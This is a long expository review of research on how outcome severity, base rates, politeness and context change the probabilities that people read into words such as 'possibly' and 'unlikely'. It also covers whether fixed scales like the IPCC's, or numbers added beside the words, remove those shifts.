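If speakers use stronger words for severe events, a listener who knew this would read the same word as a lower probability when the outcome is worse. In the Bayesian formula for such a listener, severity changes how likely the speaker is to use the word at each probability.

Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 5%, 20% and 40% equally often, both for mild events and for severe ones. The table shows how often this hypothetical forecaster says "unlikely".

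| Forecaster's probability | 5% | 20% | 40% | Average probability behind "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild event | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 21% |
| Severe event | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 10% |

For the severe event, the average is

$$\frac{0.7\times 5\%+0.4\times 20\%}{0.7+0.4}\approx 10\%$$

The forecaster usually calls a 5% chance of a mild event "very unlikely" but a 5% chance of a severe event "unlikely". At 40%, the forecaster always uses a stronger word for the severe event. An accurate listener should therefore take "unlikely" to mean about half as high a probability for the severe event as for the mild one, even though their base rates are the same.

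This is the reverse of the severity effect, in which the participants of Bonnefon and Villejoubert and of Harris and Corner read the words as higher probabilities for the worse outcome. If they were listening to speakers like the students who played forecasters, the two shifts would add together. For example, a forecaster who thinks a hurricane has a 10% chance might call it "likely", and viewers might then take "likely" to mean a higher probability than usual because a hurricane is destructive.

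The listeners might still be right in other settings. A forecaster who wants people to prepare for a storm has a reason to choose a strong word, while a doctor breaking bad news may prefer a weak one. A patient who expects a doctor to soften the news should take the same word to mean a higher probability when the illness is severe. Bonnefon and Villejoubert call the effect a bias, but the doctor in their scenario was imaginary, so there was no intended probability to compare with the answers.

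### Studies that found no effect

Sutherland and colleagues asked cancer patients about verbal descriptions of the side effects of a blood transfusion. According to Wallsten and Budescu, the patients responded similarly whether the side effect was death or illness. Severity could still have had an effect, because patients probably think that death is the rarer side effect. The base-rate effect should then have lowered their readings for death. If it did, something else must have raised them again, and severity is the obvious candidate.

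The invented reader of "slight chance" shows how this could happen. Severity added 4 points to the reading for skin cancer, which left it 5 points below the reading for an upset stomach. If severity had added 9 points, both readings would have been about 21% and the experimenter would have found no difference. Alternatively, the patients may have ignored both base rates and severity. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring how common the patients thought each side effect was.

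Researchers disagree about what Fischer and Jungermann (1996) found. Their paper's title asks whether "rarely" means the same for headaches as for blindness. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite the study as a demonstration of the severity effect, while Harris and Corner count it as a study that found none. Either way, headaches are far more common than blindness, so comparing them requires the same control for base rates that comparing Weber and Hilton's illnesses did.

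Studies of good outcomes also raise doubt about whether the effect is specific to bad outcomes. Mullet and Rivet (1991) asked people to interpret 24 French expressions in predictions about whether a child would pass or fail a test. On average, participants gave the same expression a higher number when the prediction was about passing. If worse outcomes always raised readings, the numbers should have been higher for failing. Base rates may explain this result too, because people may expect most children to pass.

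Cohen and Wallsten's experiments with lotteries are easier to interpret, because a researcher can change the size of a prize without changing the chance of winning it. Weber reports that people took probability words to mean higher probabilities when the outcome was more desirable. The severity effect may therefore be part of a broader pattern in which readings rise with the stakes, whether good or bad.

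### Size and reliability

The effect sizes from the two main sets of experiments are not directly comparable. Harris and Corner reported partial eta squared, while Bonnefon and Villejoubert reported Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of people's answers. For two separate groups of equal size, the conversion is

$$d=2\sqrt{\frac{\eta_p^2}{1-\eta_p^2}}$$

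The table applies it to Harris and Corner's three studies, on the assumption that they compared separate groups. The intervals are approximate.

| Experiment | Participants | $d$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Corner, first study | 101 | 0.59 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Harris and Corner, second study | 83 | 0.62 | 0.2 to 1.1 |
| Harris and Corner, third study | 191 | 0.41 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Bonnefon and Villejoubert | 810 | 0.23 | – |

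The largest of these experiments found the smallest effect, which often happens when small studies overestimate an effect. But the materials also differed. Deafness and insomnia are both unpleasant, whereas the high island may have faced little harm, so the outcomes Harris and Corner compared may have differed more in severity. The intervals for their studies all extend down to about 0.2 or lower, so their results are compatible with an effect as small as the one for deafness.

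An effect of 0.23 is small compared with the disagreement between people. In Bonnefon and Villejoubert's data, the standard deviation of the peaks was more than 30 points for each condition, about four times the 8-point shift. If the answers followed bell curves, a randomly chosen person's reading for deafness would be higher than another person's reading for insomnia about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. With a $d$ of 0.5, it would be about 64%. Knowing the severity therefore does little to predict how one patient will understand "possibly", but severity could still shift the average reading by several points among thousands of patients who read a leaflet.

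Readers probably take a word to mean a somewhat higher probability when the outcome is worse, though the direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Weber and Hilton found the effect with illnesses that differed in base rate, Bonnefon and Villejoubert found it with illnesses that were equally common, and Harris and Corner found it three times with a single event. The studies that found no effect, or the opposite effect, separated severity from rarity less well.

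That conclusion is weakest for outcomes that could kill. The possible fall in Weber and Hilton's results concerns those outcomes, and an experiment with only one mild and one severe outcome could not detect it. Researchers would need to test at least three levels of severity for the same event. They could, for example, describe a flood that would ruin a field, destroy empty houses or drown people in their homes, give each version to a separate group, and ask what the forecaster meant by "possible".

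## Why severity raises the reading: politeness, costly errors and vivid outcomes

The severity effect has three main explanations. Listeners may suspect that the speaker is softening bad news, they may prefer to guess too high when guessing too low would do more harm, or a frightening outcome may seem more likely to them.

### Politeness

The politeness explanation starts from "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for a person's public self-esteem. Criticism, demands and bad news threaten face, so people often hedge them. A dinner guest might call a soup "possibly a little salty" even when it is too salty for anyone to finish. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a study of American English speakers by Youmans (2001), in which 39% of probability terms served to protect someone's face rather than to convey a chance.

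Patients who know this habit may take "you will possibly suffer from deafness" as tact and conclude that the doctor thinks deafness is quite likely. They have less reason to suspect tact when the condition is insomnia. If this explanation is right, severity makes more people think the doctor is being tactful, but it doesn't change what "possibly" means to people who think the doctor is unsure.

To test this, the researchers asked their 810 participants why the doctor had called each condition "possible". Participants could answer that the doctor was not sure it would happen or wanted to announce the news tactfully.

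| | Doctor unsure | Doctor tactful | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia: participants | 669 | 141 | 810 |
| Insomnia: average peak | 57% | 71% | 59% |
| Deafness: participants | 324 | 486 | 810 |
| Deafness: average peak | 55% | 74% | 67% |

Only 17.4% thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia, compared with 60% for deafness. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure in both cases showed no severity effect, with average peaks of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

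Combining the two groups in each condition has to give that condition's overall average, so that alone proves nothing. A better check uses the same two readings for both conditions and changes only the share of people who suspect tact. Across both conditions, the average peak was about 56% for people who thought the doctor was unsure and 73% for people who thought the doctor was tactful. The predicted peaks are then

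$$\text{insomnia: } 0.826\times 56\%+0.174\times 73\%\approx 59\%$$

$$\text{deafness: } 0.40\times 56\%+0.60\times 73\%\approx 66\%$$

These are very close to the actual peaks of 59% and 67%, so the difference in how many people suspected tact could account for nearly the whole effect.

The people who suspected tact probably weren't just people who give "possibly" a high number anyway. Of the 810 participants, 374 thought the doctor was unsure about insomnia but tactful about deafness, while only 29 thought the reverse. For insomnia, the average peak for those 374 must have been about 57%, the same as for the 295 who never suspected tact. If nobody else's reading changed, the 374 must have read "possibly" about 17 points higher for deafness than for insomnia to produce the average shift of 8 points across all participants.

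### Did the suspicion come first?

A more serious problem is that participants judged the doctor's motive after giving their percentages. Someone who had already given deafness a high percentage might have chosen "tactful" because "not sure" no longer seemed to fit.

An experiment in Clelland's *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity in the Production and Comprehension* (2022) suggests that this can happen. The 673 participants imagined a doctor telling them that "a few", "some", "many" or "most" people suffer insomnia or deafness after taking a drug, then chose between the same two motives. Tact was chosen by 42–45% for "many" and "most", compared with 22–30% for "a few" and "some". If people were judging tact, the pattern should have been the reverse, because weak words play down the risk. Clelland's explanation is that a doctor who says "most people suffer deafness" doesn't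 sound unsure, which leaves tact as the only answer.

Even so, people probably don't choose the motive only to justify a number they have already given. In *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, Sirota and Juanchich (2015) report that in earlier studies the perceived motive affected readings whichever question came first. In *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, Sirota and Juanchich (2012) describe four separate experiments in which they varied how much tact listeners could expect, for example by describing the speaker as blunt or tactful. Some listeners treated even a figure such as 50% as a tactful understatement, and they judged the risk differently from those who took it as a plain estimate.

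Bonnefon and Villejoubert excluded 131 people who considered insomnia worse than deafness, but these people could have provided another test. If politeness causes the effect, they should have suspected tact more often when the condition was insomnia, and given insomnia the higher probability.

### Other words and milder threats

The main experiment tested only "possibly", but there is some evidence for other words. In *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005) gave 112 students at a British business school neutral statements, such as a forecast of a snowstorm in Scotland, and statements that threatened the listener's face, such as "you have made a big mistake". The average peak for "possibly" was 58% in neutral statements and 70% in threatening ones. For "probably" it was 67% and 80%.

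Some of the threatening statements were trivial, such as having to pay for the cinema tickets. They help separate politeness from severity, because neither the harm from a wrong estimate nor a frightening outcome can easily explain a higher reading for a cinema bill. But speakers are also better placed to know who will pay for the tickets than whether it will snow in Scotland, so listeners may have expected them to be surer.

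The researchers had expected the peaks for threatening statements to be close to 100%, as they would be if listeners treated the word as pure courtesy. The peaks were well below that, so most listeners who suspect tact still seem to think the speaker has some doubt.

Another experiment, which Clelland describes, compared good and bad news. Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009) asked people to imagine reading a poem to an audience. When they heard that "some people loved your poem", 17% thought that maybe everyone had. When they heard that some people had hated it, 42% thought that maybe everyone had.

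In Clelland's own experiment with side effects, people suspected tact more often about deafness (39.5%) than about insomnia (30.8%), but severity had no significant effect on how likely they thought they were to get the side effect ($p=0.051$). This is only weak evidence against the politeness explanation. If suspecting tact adds 17 points to a reading, an extra 8.7% of people suspecting it would raise the average by

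$$0.087\times 17\approx 1.5\text{ points}$$

which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

### Do speakers soften bad news?

Listeners are right to adjust for tact only if speakers use weaker words for bad news. Sirota and Juanchich asked 132 Americans to tell a friend about a 50% chance that the friend's used car would break down and a 50% chance that the friend's shares would lose value. For each, they chose one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and gave their reason. Tact or caution accounted for 42% of the reasons.

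The researchers converted the phrases into percentages using each speaker's own definitions. Speakers who wanted to be informative conveyed an average chance of 57%. Cautious speakers conveyed about 12 points less and tactful speakers about 7 points less. The tactful speakers' weaker phrases therefore conveyed, on average, almost exactly the 50% they had in mind. A listener who added 17 points to allow for their tact would have put the chance at about 67%, which is much too high.

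Speakers in Clelland's experiments softened their words even less. In one, 474 people played a specialist whose patient had a 45–55% chance of a disease. They chose whether to say that "a few", "some", "many" or "most" patients with the same test results had it. They chose "some" more often when speaking to the patient than when writing to the family doctor (76.5% against 65.7%), and "many" less often (17.2% against 26.3%). They took "some" to mean 37% and "many" 64%, so the change lowered the average proportion they conveyed by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

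When people write in their own words, they may not soften the probability. In *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news*, Clelland and Haigh (2023) had 200 people write a letter giving the diagnosis of a serious disease, either to the patient or to the patient's doctor. Letters to patients contained nearly three times as many phrases such as "unfortunately" and "I'm sorry", but not significantly more hedges such as "possibly". Another 200 people each read one letter and judged how likely the patient was to have the disease. Their judgments did not differ significantly between letters to patients and letters to doctors.

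Clelland and Haigh also describe an experiment by Holtgraves and Perdew (2016), in which people had to write a message explaining that a friend's drinking might be why the friend was failing at university. The writers rarely used explicit words of uncertainty, but they were more indirect when addressing the friend than someone else. A second group read the messages and gave lower probabilities when the wording was more indirect. Readers who see through polite wording should do the opposite. But the writers' certainty also affected how indirect they were, so the lower probabilities may have been partly correct.

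### Forecasts that threaten nobody's face

Harris and Corner object that politeness can't explain the severity effect in their own experiments, because the forecasts were impersonal. A statement about what might happen to an island doesn't threaten the listener's self-esteem, so a speaker wouldn't need to soften it to be polite.

Listeners might still think that forecasters use probability words to protect themselves from blame for a wrong prediction. Juanchich, Sirota and Butler (2012) found that this was the most common interpretation in the five experiments they report in *The perceived functions of linguistic risk quantifiers and their effect on risk*.

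This answers only part of the objection. Fear of blame was the most common interpretation for good outcomes as well as bad ones, so it explains the severity effect only if people suspect it more often when the outcome is worse. If listeners think forecasters exaggerate because missing a flood brings more blame than a false alarm, this suspicion should lower their readings. Four of the responses Sirota and Juanchich collected gave a "better safe than sorry" reason for overstating the risk. Politeness is therefore a good explanation of the severity effect in conversations between doctors and patients, but a weak one in public forecasts.

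### Costly errors

A listener may also give a higher number because guessing too low would do more harm than guessing too high by the same amount. Someone who underestimates the chance of deafness may skip a hearing test and lose their hearing, while someone who overestimates it may waste an afternoon at a clinic. Weber calls this imbalance an asymmetric loss function and uses it to explain the severity effect.

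Suppose a listener must give a single number $r$ for the probability a speaker has in mind. Each point by which $r$ is too low costs $a$, and each point by which it is too high costs $b$. Let $F(r)$ be the listener's probability that the speaker's figure is below $r$. Raising $r$ slightly saves $a$ if the speaker's figure is higher than $r$ and costs $b$ if it is lower. The listener should therefore keep raising $r$ until the two balance:

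$$a\,(1-F(r))=b\,F(r),\qquad\text{so}\qquad F(r)=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the listener thinks that "possibly" could mean anything from 10% to 50%, with every value equally likely, equal costs give the midpoint, 30%. If guessing too low costs three times as much as guessing too high, $F(r)$ should be $3/4$, which gives

$$r=10\%+\tfrac{3}{4}\times 40\%=40\%$$

The listener's beliefs about what the speaker meant are the same in both cases. Only the number the listener reports has changed.

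This shift is larger for vaguer words. If the listener had narrowed the speaker's meaning to between 28% and 32%, the same costs would raise the answer by only one point, from 30% to 31%. The shift should disappear when nobody can act on the estimate, and reverse when a false alarm is the worse mistake, for example when it would lead to dangerous surgery.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment in *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009). People saw a display that represented a probability directly and were asked to estimate it. They gave higher estimates when the event was extremely bad than when it was fairly neutral. People could do something about the event, as the explanation requires. Politeness can't explain the result, because no speaker was involved.

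Costly errors explain the experiment on deafness and insomnia less well. All 810 participants considered deafness worse, so all of them had a reason to give it a higher number. Yet the 295 who thought the doctor was unsure in both cases gave the two conditions practically the same number. Participants also had no decision to make, and the question was what the doctor thought, not what they should prepare for. If people were carrying over a habit of caution from real life, those 295 should have shown it too.

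Another of Clelland's experiments is also hard to explain in this way. In it, 697 people received an exact chance of catching a disease, such as 1 in 7, and judged the risk higher for Ebola than for Lyme disease. An exact ratio has no range of meanings from which they could choose a cautious number. Participants might have doubted that the ratio applied to them, but such doubts should have lowered their estimates for Ebola, because most people would expect it to be much rarer than Lyme disease.

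### Counting the cost twice

Choosing a cautious number can lead to a bad decision if the listener then takes the severity of the outcome into account again. Suppose that a treatment costs 25 units of money, time and discomfort, and that it fully prevents an illness that would cost 100. A patient whose chance of the illness is $p$ should have the treatment if

$$100\,p>25,\qquad\text{that is, if } p>25\%$$

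If the illness cost only 50, the threshold would be 50%. A worse illness justifies treatment at a lower probability, so the threshold already takes severity into account.

The doctor says that there is a "slight chance" of the illness, which the patient takes to mean anything from 5% to 35%, with every value equally likely. The average is 20%, so the patient should decline the treatment. But going without it when the illness comes costs 75 more than having it, while having it needlessly costs 25. A patient who uses this 3-to-1 ratio to choose a cautious number gets

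$$5\%+\tfrac{3}{4}\times 30\%=27.5\%$$

This is above the threshold, so the patient has the treatment. If 100 patients did the same, they would pay 2,500 to avoid an expected loss of 2,000. The mistake is to count the cost of the illness twice, once to lower the threshold and again to raise the probability.

### Vivid and arousing outcomes

A severe outcome may also seem more likely because it is easy to picture or stirs up strong feelings. Weber and Hilton suggested an early version of this idea, the "worry effect," in which severe events draw people's attention to the higher probabilities a word could stand for.

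Risen and Gilovich (2007), in *Another Look at Why People Are Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets*, found a similar effect with tickets that all had the same chance of winning. People thought a ticket they had traded away was more likely to win than one they had kept. The more upset they would be if the traded ticket won, the more likely they thought it was to win. Risen and Gilovich found evidence that imagining the ticket winning made a win seem more likely.

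It is less clear that vividness explains the difference between deafness and insomnia. Insomnia should be easier to imagine, because most people have had a sleepless night and few have lost their hearing. If ease of imagining were the main cause, "possible" insomnia might well have received the higher number. Deafness might still be more vivid in the sense that it is more upsetting to think about.

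Vosgerau (2010), in *How Prevalent Is Wishful Thinking?*, argues that the cause is arousal. Having something at stake makes people tense or excited, and they mistake this feeling for a sign that the outcome is likely. This should happen with hoped-for outcomes as well as feared ones, so it could also explain why people give higher numbers for more desirable lottery prizes. Politeness and the danger of underestimating a threat can't easily explain that.

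But other evidence suggests that bad feelings lower people's estimates. Lench (2009), in *Automatic Optimism*, linked neutral future events with positive or negative feelings. People judged the events linked with positive feelings to be likely and those linked with negative feelings to be unlikely. The bias shrank when people could attribute their feelings to something else. If feelings affect how people read probability words in the same way, severity should lower their readings.

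Perhaps strong arousal raises estimates, while mild dislike lets people dismiss an unwelcome possibility. This would reconcile the two sets of results but make it hard to predict whether a given illness will raise or lower estimates. Lench and Vosgerau both studied people's own estimates of whether something would happen, which can differ from what people think a speaker meant. For example, someone can feel sure that they won't go deaf and still think that the doctor's "possibly" meant 60%.

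### Sound inference, prudent reporting or error

More than one of these explanations could be true, but experiments could separate them by changing one thing at a time. The table shows how each change should alter the severity effect if only one explanation is true.

| Change to the experiment | Politeness | Costly errors | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners know that the speaker is blunt | Smaller effect | No change | No change |
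| Nobody can act on the estimate | No change | No effect | No change |
| Listeners earn money for accuracy, with equal penalties for guessing too high and too low | No change | Smaller effect | No change |
| Listeners attribute their tension to something else, such as strong coffee | No change | No change | Smaller effect |

If listeners raise their reading because they suspect politeness, they are right to do so as long as speakers soften their words as much as listeners assume. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review article, describes doctors who say a tumor is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Their patients would be right to read the word as a higher probability. But the speakers in the experiments softened their words by about 12 points at most, and often by much less, while listeners who suspected tact seem to have added about 17. Most of those speakers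 were not doctors, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that listeners overcorrect. Patients who allow for tact will also misunderstand a doctor who says "possibly" out of real uncertainty.

If people report a higher number because underestimating the risk could have serious consequences, doing so can be prudent. Suppose a clinic offers a hearing test to everyone who reports a risk above 40%, however severe the possible outcome. A patient who reports a cautious number makes up for the rule's failure to consider severity. But patients who weigh severity themselves would count it twice if they used that number, and would take too many precautions. The higher number also misstates what the doctor thinks, even if it is sensible to plan around.

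If vividness or arousal makes listeners infer a higher probability, they are making an error. A listener's fear isn't evidence of what the doctor meant or of how common the disease is.

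## Whether fixed scales and added numbers remove the shifts

Organizations that publish many forecasts often try to prevent misunderstanding with a fixed scale, an official list that ties each probability word to one numerical range, whatever the event. If speakers and listeners both followed it, "unlikely" would mean the same thing for snow flurries as for a hurricane.

| Scale | Terms and ranges |
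|---|---|
| US National Weather Service, for rain and snow | Slight chance: 10% or 20%. Chance: 30%, 40% or 50%. Likely: 60% or 70%. |
| IPCC, for findings about the climate | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1%. Very unlikely: 0–10%. Unlikely: 0–33%. About as likely as not: 33–66%. Likely: 66–100%. Very likely: 90–100%. Virtually certain: 99–100%. |
| European Union, for side effects of medicines | Very rare: under 1 in 10,000. Rare: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Uncommon: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Common: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Very common: 1 in 10 or more. |

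The weather terms come from the service's 1984 manual, which Wallsten and Budescu describe. The IPCC's ranges come from its 2011 guidance, which Juanchich (2020) compares with wordings that avoid negative terms. In the IPCC's 2001 report the ranges did not overlap, and "unlikely" meant 10–33%. In the 2011 guidance they do overlap, so an event with a 0.5% chance is "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". Wintle and colleagues point out that few readers would guess this, and many may think "likely" stops where "very likely" begins.

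### The case for standard meanings

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the average meanings of 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, so Mosteller and Youtz thought that official definitions might work. They made an exception for "possible", because people disagree too much about what it means.

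They also found that adding "very" roughly halves a word's distance from the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points short of certainty, then "very likely" means about 85%. People would need to learn very little to use a scale that followed this rule.

Stable averages across studies don't rule out a base-rate effect. Suppose people take a word to mean 20% for rare events and 40% for common ones. Every study with an even mix of the two will find an average of 30%, and an agency that adopts 30% as the official meaning will be wrong about how people read the word in both cases.

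Wallsten and Budescu set two conditions for a standard scale. People must be able to set aside the ordinary meanings of the words, and those meanings must not vary with context. The evidence is against both. Weather forecasters had used "chance" under a fixed definition for years, yet they read it as 39% for one medical event and 18% for another. The base-rate and severity experiments show that ordinary meanings vary with context.

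Readers who know the scale and can ignore the ordinary meanings of its words will understand it even if those meanings vary. If the ordinary meanings are stable and the scale matches them, even readers who have never seen the scale will understand it. Most of the public has never seen the scales, so variation in ordinary meanings is a problem for them however well experts follow the definitions.

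Even people who know a scale perfectly have good reason to let the base rate affect their reading, because each term covers a range. If "unlikely" can mean anything from 0% to 33%, a careful reader will expect a figure near the bottom for a rare event and near the top for a more common one. The scale only limits how far apart the two readings can be, and "very common" on the European scale covers such a wide range that the limit hardly matters. A patient who knows the official definition might sensibly take the term to mean 80% for hair loss during chemotherapy and 15% for a headache after a vaccination.

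### When only the speaker follows the scale

Patt and Schrag feared that a fixed scale could make communication worse. From an experiment about a hurricane and snow flurries, they had concluded that forecasters exaggerate the chance of severe events and that viewers allow for this, so the two habits cancel out. A forecaster might call a 10% chance of a hurricane a "medium likelihood", and viewers, expecting some exaggeration, would take this to mean about 10%.

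A fixed scale stops forecasters from exaggerating, but viewers may still allow for exaggeration. Patt and Schrag supposed that the hurricane would do \$10 million of damage and the flurries \$10,000. If the forecaster now calls both events "unlikely", viewers might put the hurricane at 5% and the flurries at 15%. The table also includes the opposite case, in which viewers read the word as a higher probability for the severe event.

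| | Forecaster's view | Viewers discount severe events | Viewers inflate severe events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 10%, or \$1,000,000 | 5%, or \$500,000 | 15%, or \$1,500,000 |
| Snow flurries | 10%, or \$1,000 | 15%, or \$1,500 | 5%, or \$500 |
| Total expected loss | \$1,001,000 | \$501,500 | \$1,500,500 |

Viewers are off by 5 points on each event, but the errors don't balance, because nearly all the possible damage comes from the hurricane. In Patt and Schrag's version, the public would prepare for only half of the expected loss. Fairly priced hurricane insurance would look overpriced, so people would buy too little. Patt and Schrag worried that the IPCC's readers would underestimate the most dangerous effects of climate change in the same way.

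The later experiments by Bonnefon and Villejoubert and by Harris and Corner found the opposite shift in listeners, which makes the last column of the table the more likely outcome and strengthens the case for a fixed scale. In Patt and Schrag's account, listeners discount what forecasters exaggerate, so a scale that corrects only the forecasters leaves the listeners' error without an offset. If listeners instead inflate the likelihood of severe events further, the two errors add together, and a scale removes the forecasters' part.

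Their practical advice holds in both cases. They wanted scientists to state the numerical range next to the word, draw readers' attention to the definitions, and work through decisions with the numbers. An agency should not choose stronger words for severe events to make up for a discount that listeners probably don't apply. The right correction is especially hard to guess for an event such as the rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would be very severe and has no recent precedent. Severity may raise the probability people take "unlikely" to mean while rarity lowers it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger for such events.

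### Words alone against words with numbers

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether people understand the IPCC's probability terms as the IPCC defines them. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's writers had in mind. One group saw only the words, another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each word.

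The table of definitions helped very little. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%, but only 3% of people who saw the words alone gave a range entirely above 90%, compared with 6% of those who could consult the table. About half of each group gave ranges for "very unlikely" that lay entirely outside the official one. People's best estimates were generally too close to 50%. Budescu and colleagues concluded that putting the range in the sentence works better than a separate table.

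In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same pattern in other countries. The study used 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages, with more than 10,000 people, according to the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority of participants put "very likely" at around 70%. For the most extreme terms, adding numbers to the words doubled the share of interpretations that agreed with the IPCC.

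Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with US intelligence reports, whose official scale has ranges that do not overlap. Their paper also gives results from two of the IPCC studies, including one with US participants that Budescu, Por and Broomell published in 2012. The table shows how often people's answers agreed with the official ranges.

| Experiment | Words alone | Definitions in a separate table | Range beside the word |
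|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC terms, US participants | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| IPCC terms, 24 countries | – | 27% | 40% |
| Intelligence terms, Wintle and colleagues | 59% | 64% | 82% |

The separate table failed mainly because people didn't look at it. In the 24-country study, they opened it one time in eight. In the intelligence study, 47% opened it at least once, and those who did used it for an average of two of the eight sentences. A box that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the word did no better, with 65% agreement.

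The higher agreement in the intelligence study probably comes from its scale, which defines "likely" as 55–80%. That range includes what most people ordinarily mean by the word, while the IPCC's "very likely" requires more than 90%. People's opinions may also affect their answers about the climate. Budescu's team found that people's interpretations of the IPCC's sentences were related to their ideology and their beliefs about climate change.

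Wintle and colleagues also compared each person's whole range with the official one. They divided the length of the overlap by the distance from the lower of the two minimums to the higher of the two maximums. For a reader who thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% when the official range is 5–20%, the overlap is

$$\frac{15-5}{20-1}=\frac{10}{19}\approx 53\%$$

The average was 32% with words alone and 66% with the range in brackets. This large improvement was easy to get, because participants had to say what the authors meant by the word, and those in the second group could score 100% by copying the range from the sentence. It is more surprising that 18% of best estimates in this group still fell outside the range people had just read.

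Better agreement with a scale doesn't show that the base-rate or severity effect has gone. For example, people might read "unlikely" as 30% for a rare event and 50% for a common one, then as 10% and 30% after the IPCC adds its range. Agreement with the range would rise from half of the answers to all of them, but the gap between the two events would still be 20 points.

None of these experiments compared rare events with common ones, or mild outcomes with severe ones, while keeping the probability word the same. The closest evidence is a remark in the 2009 paper that answers did not differ systematically between sentences with the same term. But all the sentences were about the climate, and several described changes that had already happened, so the contexts may have been too alike to produce a shift.

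### "Very common" and "40 out of 100"

*Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* comes closer to testing context, with an experiment that compared "very common" alone with "very common, 40 out of 100". People who saw only the words put the probability at 74.9% on average, and those who also saw the number put it at 53.7%. The average error was 36 percentage points without the number and 18 with it.

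Given that participants had the number in front of them, 54% is still much too high. It is what one would expect if they averaged the number with their usual reading of the words and gave the words about 39% of the weight:

$$0.39\times 74.9\%+0.61\times 40\%\approx 54\%$$

If so, "40 out of 100" would have worked better without the words. This is a guess, because the experiment had no group that saw only the number. Some people may instead have relied entirely on the number while others ignored it. The standard deviation of the answers fits that explanation, since it was slightly larger with the number (22 points) than without it (19 points).

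The researchers also varied whether the risk was general or tailored to the participant. With words alone, people read "very common" as 71.0% on average when the risk was general and 78.9% when it was tailored. With the number added, the averages were 53.5% and 54.0%, so the gap shrank from about 8 points to 0.5. Tailoring is neither a base rate nor a severity, but this is some evidence that a number can reduce the influence of context as well as the average error.

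In the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* in April 2025, Peters, Han and Lee recommended that doctors give patients numbers. They argue that patients who hear only words such as "rare" fill in the number themselves and often overestimate the danger, according to Medical Economics' *5 ways to help patients understand risk* (2025). In the magazine's version of the advice, doctors should say "2 in 100" instead of "rare". On the European scale, a side effect that 2 in 100 patients get is "common". A patient could therefore hear from the doctor that a side effect is rare and read in the leaflet that it is common, with no way of knowing that both meant 2%.

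### Numbers also depend on context

Budescu's and Wintle's teams measured agreement with a scale, and the side-effect experiment mainly measured accuracy. Windschitl and Weber (1999), in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, directly tested whether context affects how people respond to a number.

In a malaria experiment, people described a traveler's 30% risk in more certain terms when the destination was Calcutta than when it was Honolulu, even though the traveler's doctor had given that figure for the specific trip.

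The base-rate effect may not be the only explanation. Further experiments in the paper indicated that context can also affect how certain people feel by changing how typical an event seems, regardless of how common they think it is. Malaria fits most people's picture of a trip to India, which may make it feel more likely even to someone who accepts the 30%.

Windschitl and Wells (1998), in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, explain such results by distinguishing slow thinking that follows rules, such as the rules of probability, from quick thinking that works by association and comparison. Numbers prompt people to use the rules, so an experimenter who asks for a number may miss a change in how likely something feels.

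In one experiment, participants imagined holding 21 of 88 raffle tickets, which gives a 24% chance of winning. In one version, each of the five rivals held between 12 and 15 tickets. In the other, one rival held 52. One group answered on an 11-point scale of words, from "impossible" (0) to "certain" (10). Its average was 6.1 when the tickets were evenly spread and 5.3 when one rival had most of them. Another group answered in percentages, and its averages of 33% and 31% did not differ significantly. People seem to have known that their chances were about the same in both versions, but they felt more hopeful without a strong rival.

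The malaria result therefore doesn't mean that people misread the doctor, since someone who feels uneasy about Calcutta can still report correctly that the doctor said 30%. In the terms of the hearing-test example, the number settles what the patient takes the doctor to mean, but not how likely the patient believes the outcome is. It still improves on "possibly", which leaves both open.

But context may also change how people remember the number. Patt and Schrag report that when Windschitl and Weber later asked participants to recall the figure, those who had read about Calcutta remembered higher numbers. A number can also stop preventing the shifts when someone passes it on in words. A participant who calls the 30% chance "somewhat unlikely" for Calcutta and "quite unlikely" for Honolulu has already made the Calcutta risk sound larger, and a listener who expects malaria to be common there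 may take it to be larger still.

Wallsten and Budescu cite two other studies, by Mullet and Rivet and by Shapiro and Wallsten, in which context influenced the meaning of numbers. These findings don't establish that context matters as much for numbers as for words. To compare them, an experiment would have to give some people "unlikely" and others "20%" for the same pairs of rare and common events, or mild and severe ones, and ask both groups how likely the speaker thinks each event is.

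### What words convey besides a probability

Probability words also suggest whether to think about an event happening or not happening. Teigen (2025) calls this directionality and illustrates it with an exercise in which an audience completed sentences about a lottery. Most people wrote \$1,000 as the amount it was "possible" to win, then wrote it again as the amount it was "almost impossible" to win. The chance was the same, but "possible" draws attention to winning and "almost impossible" to losing.

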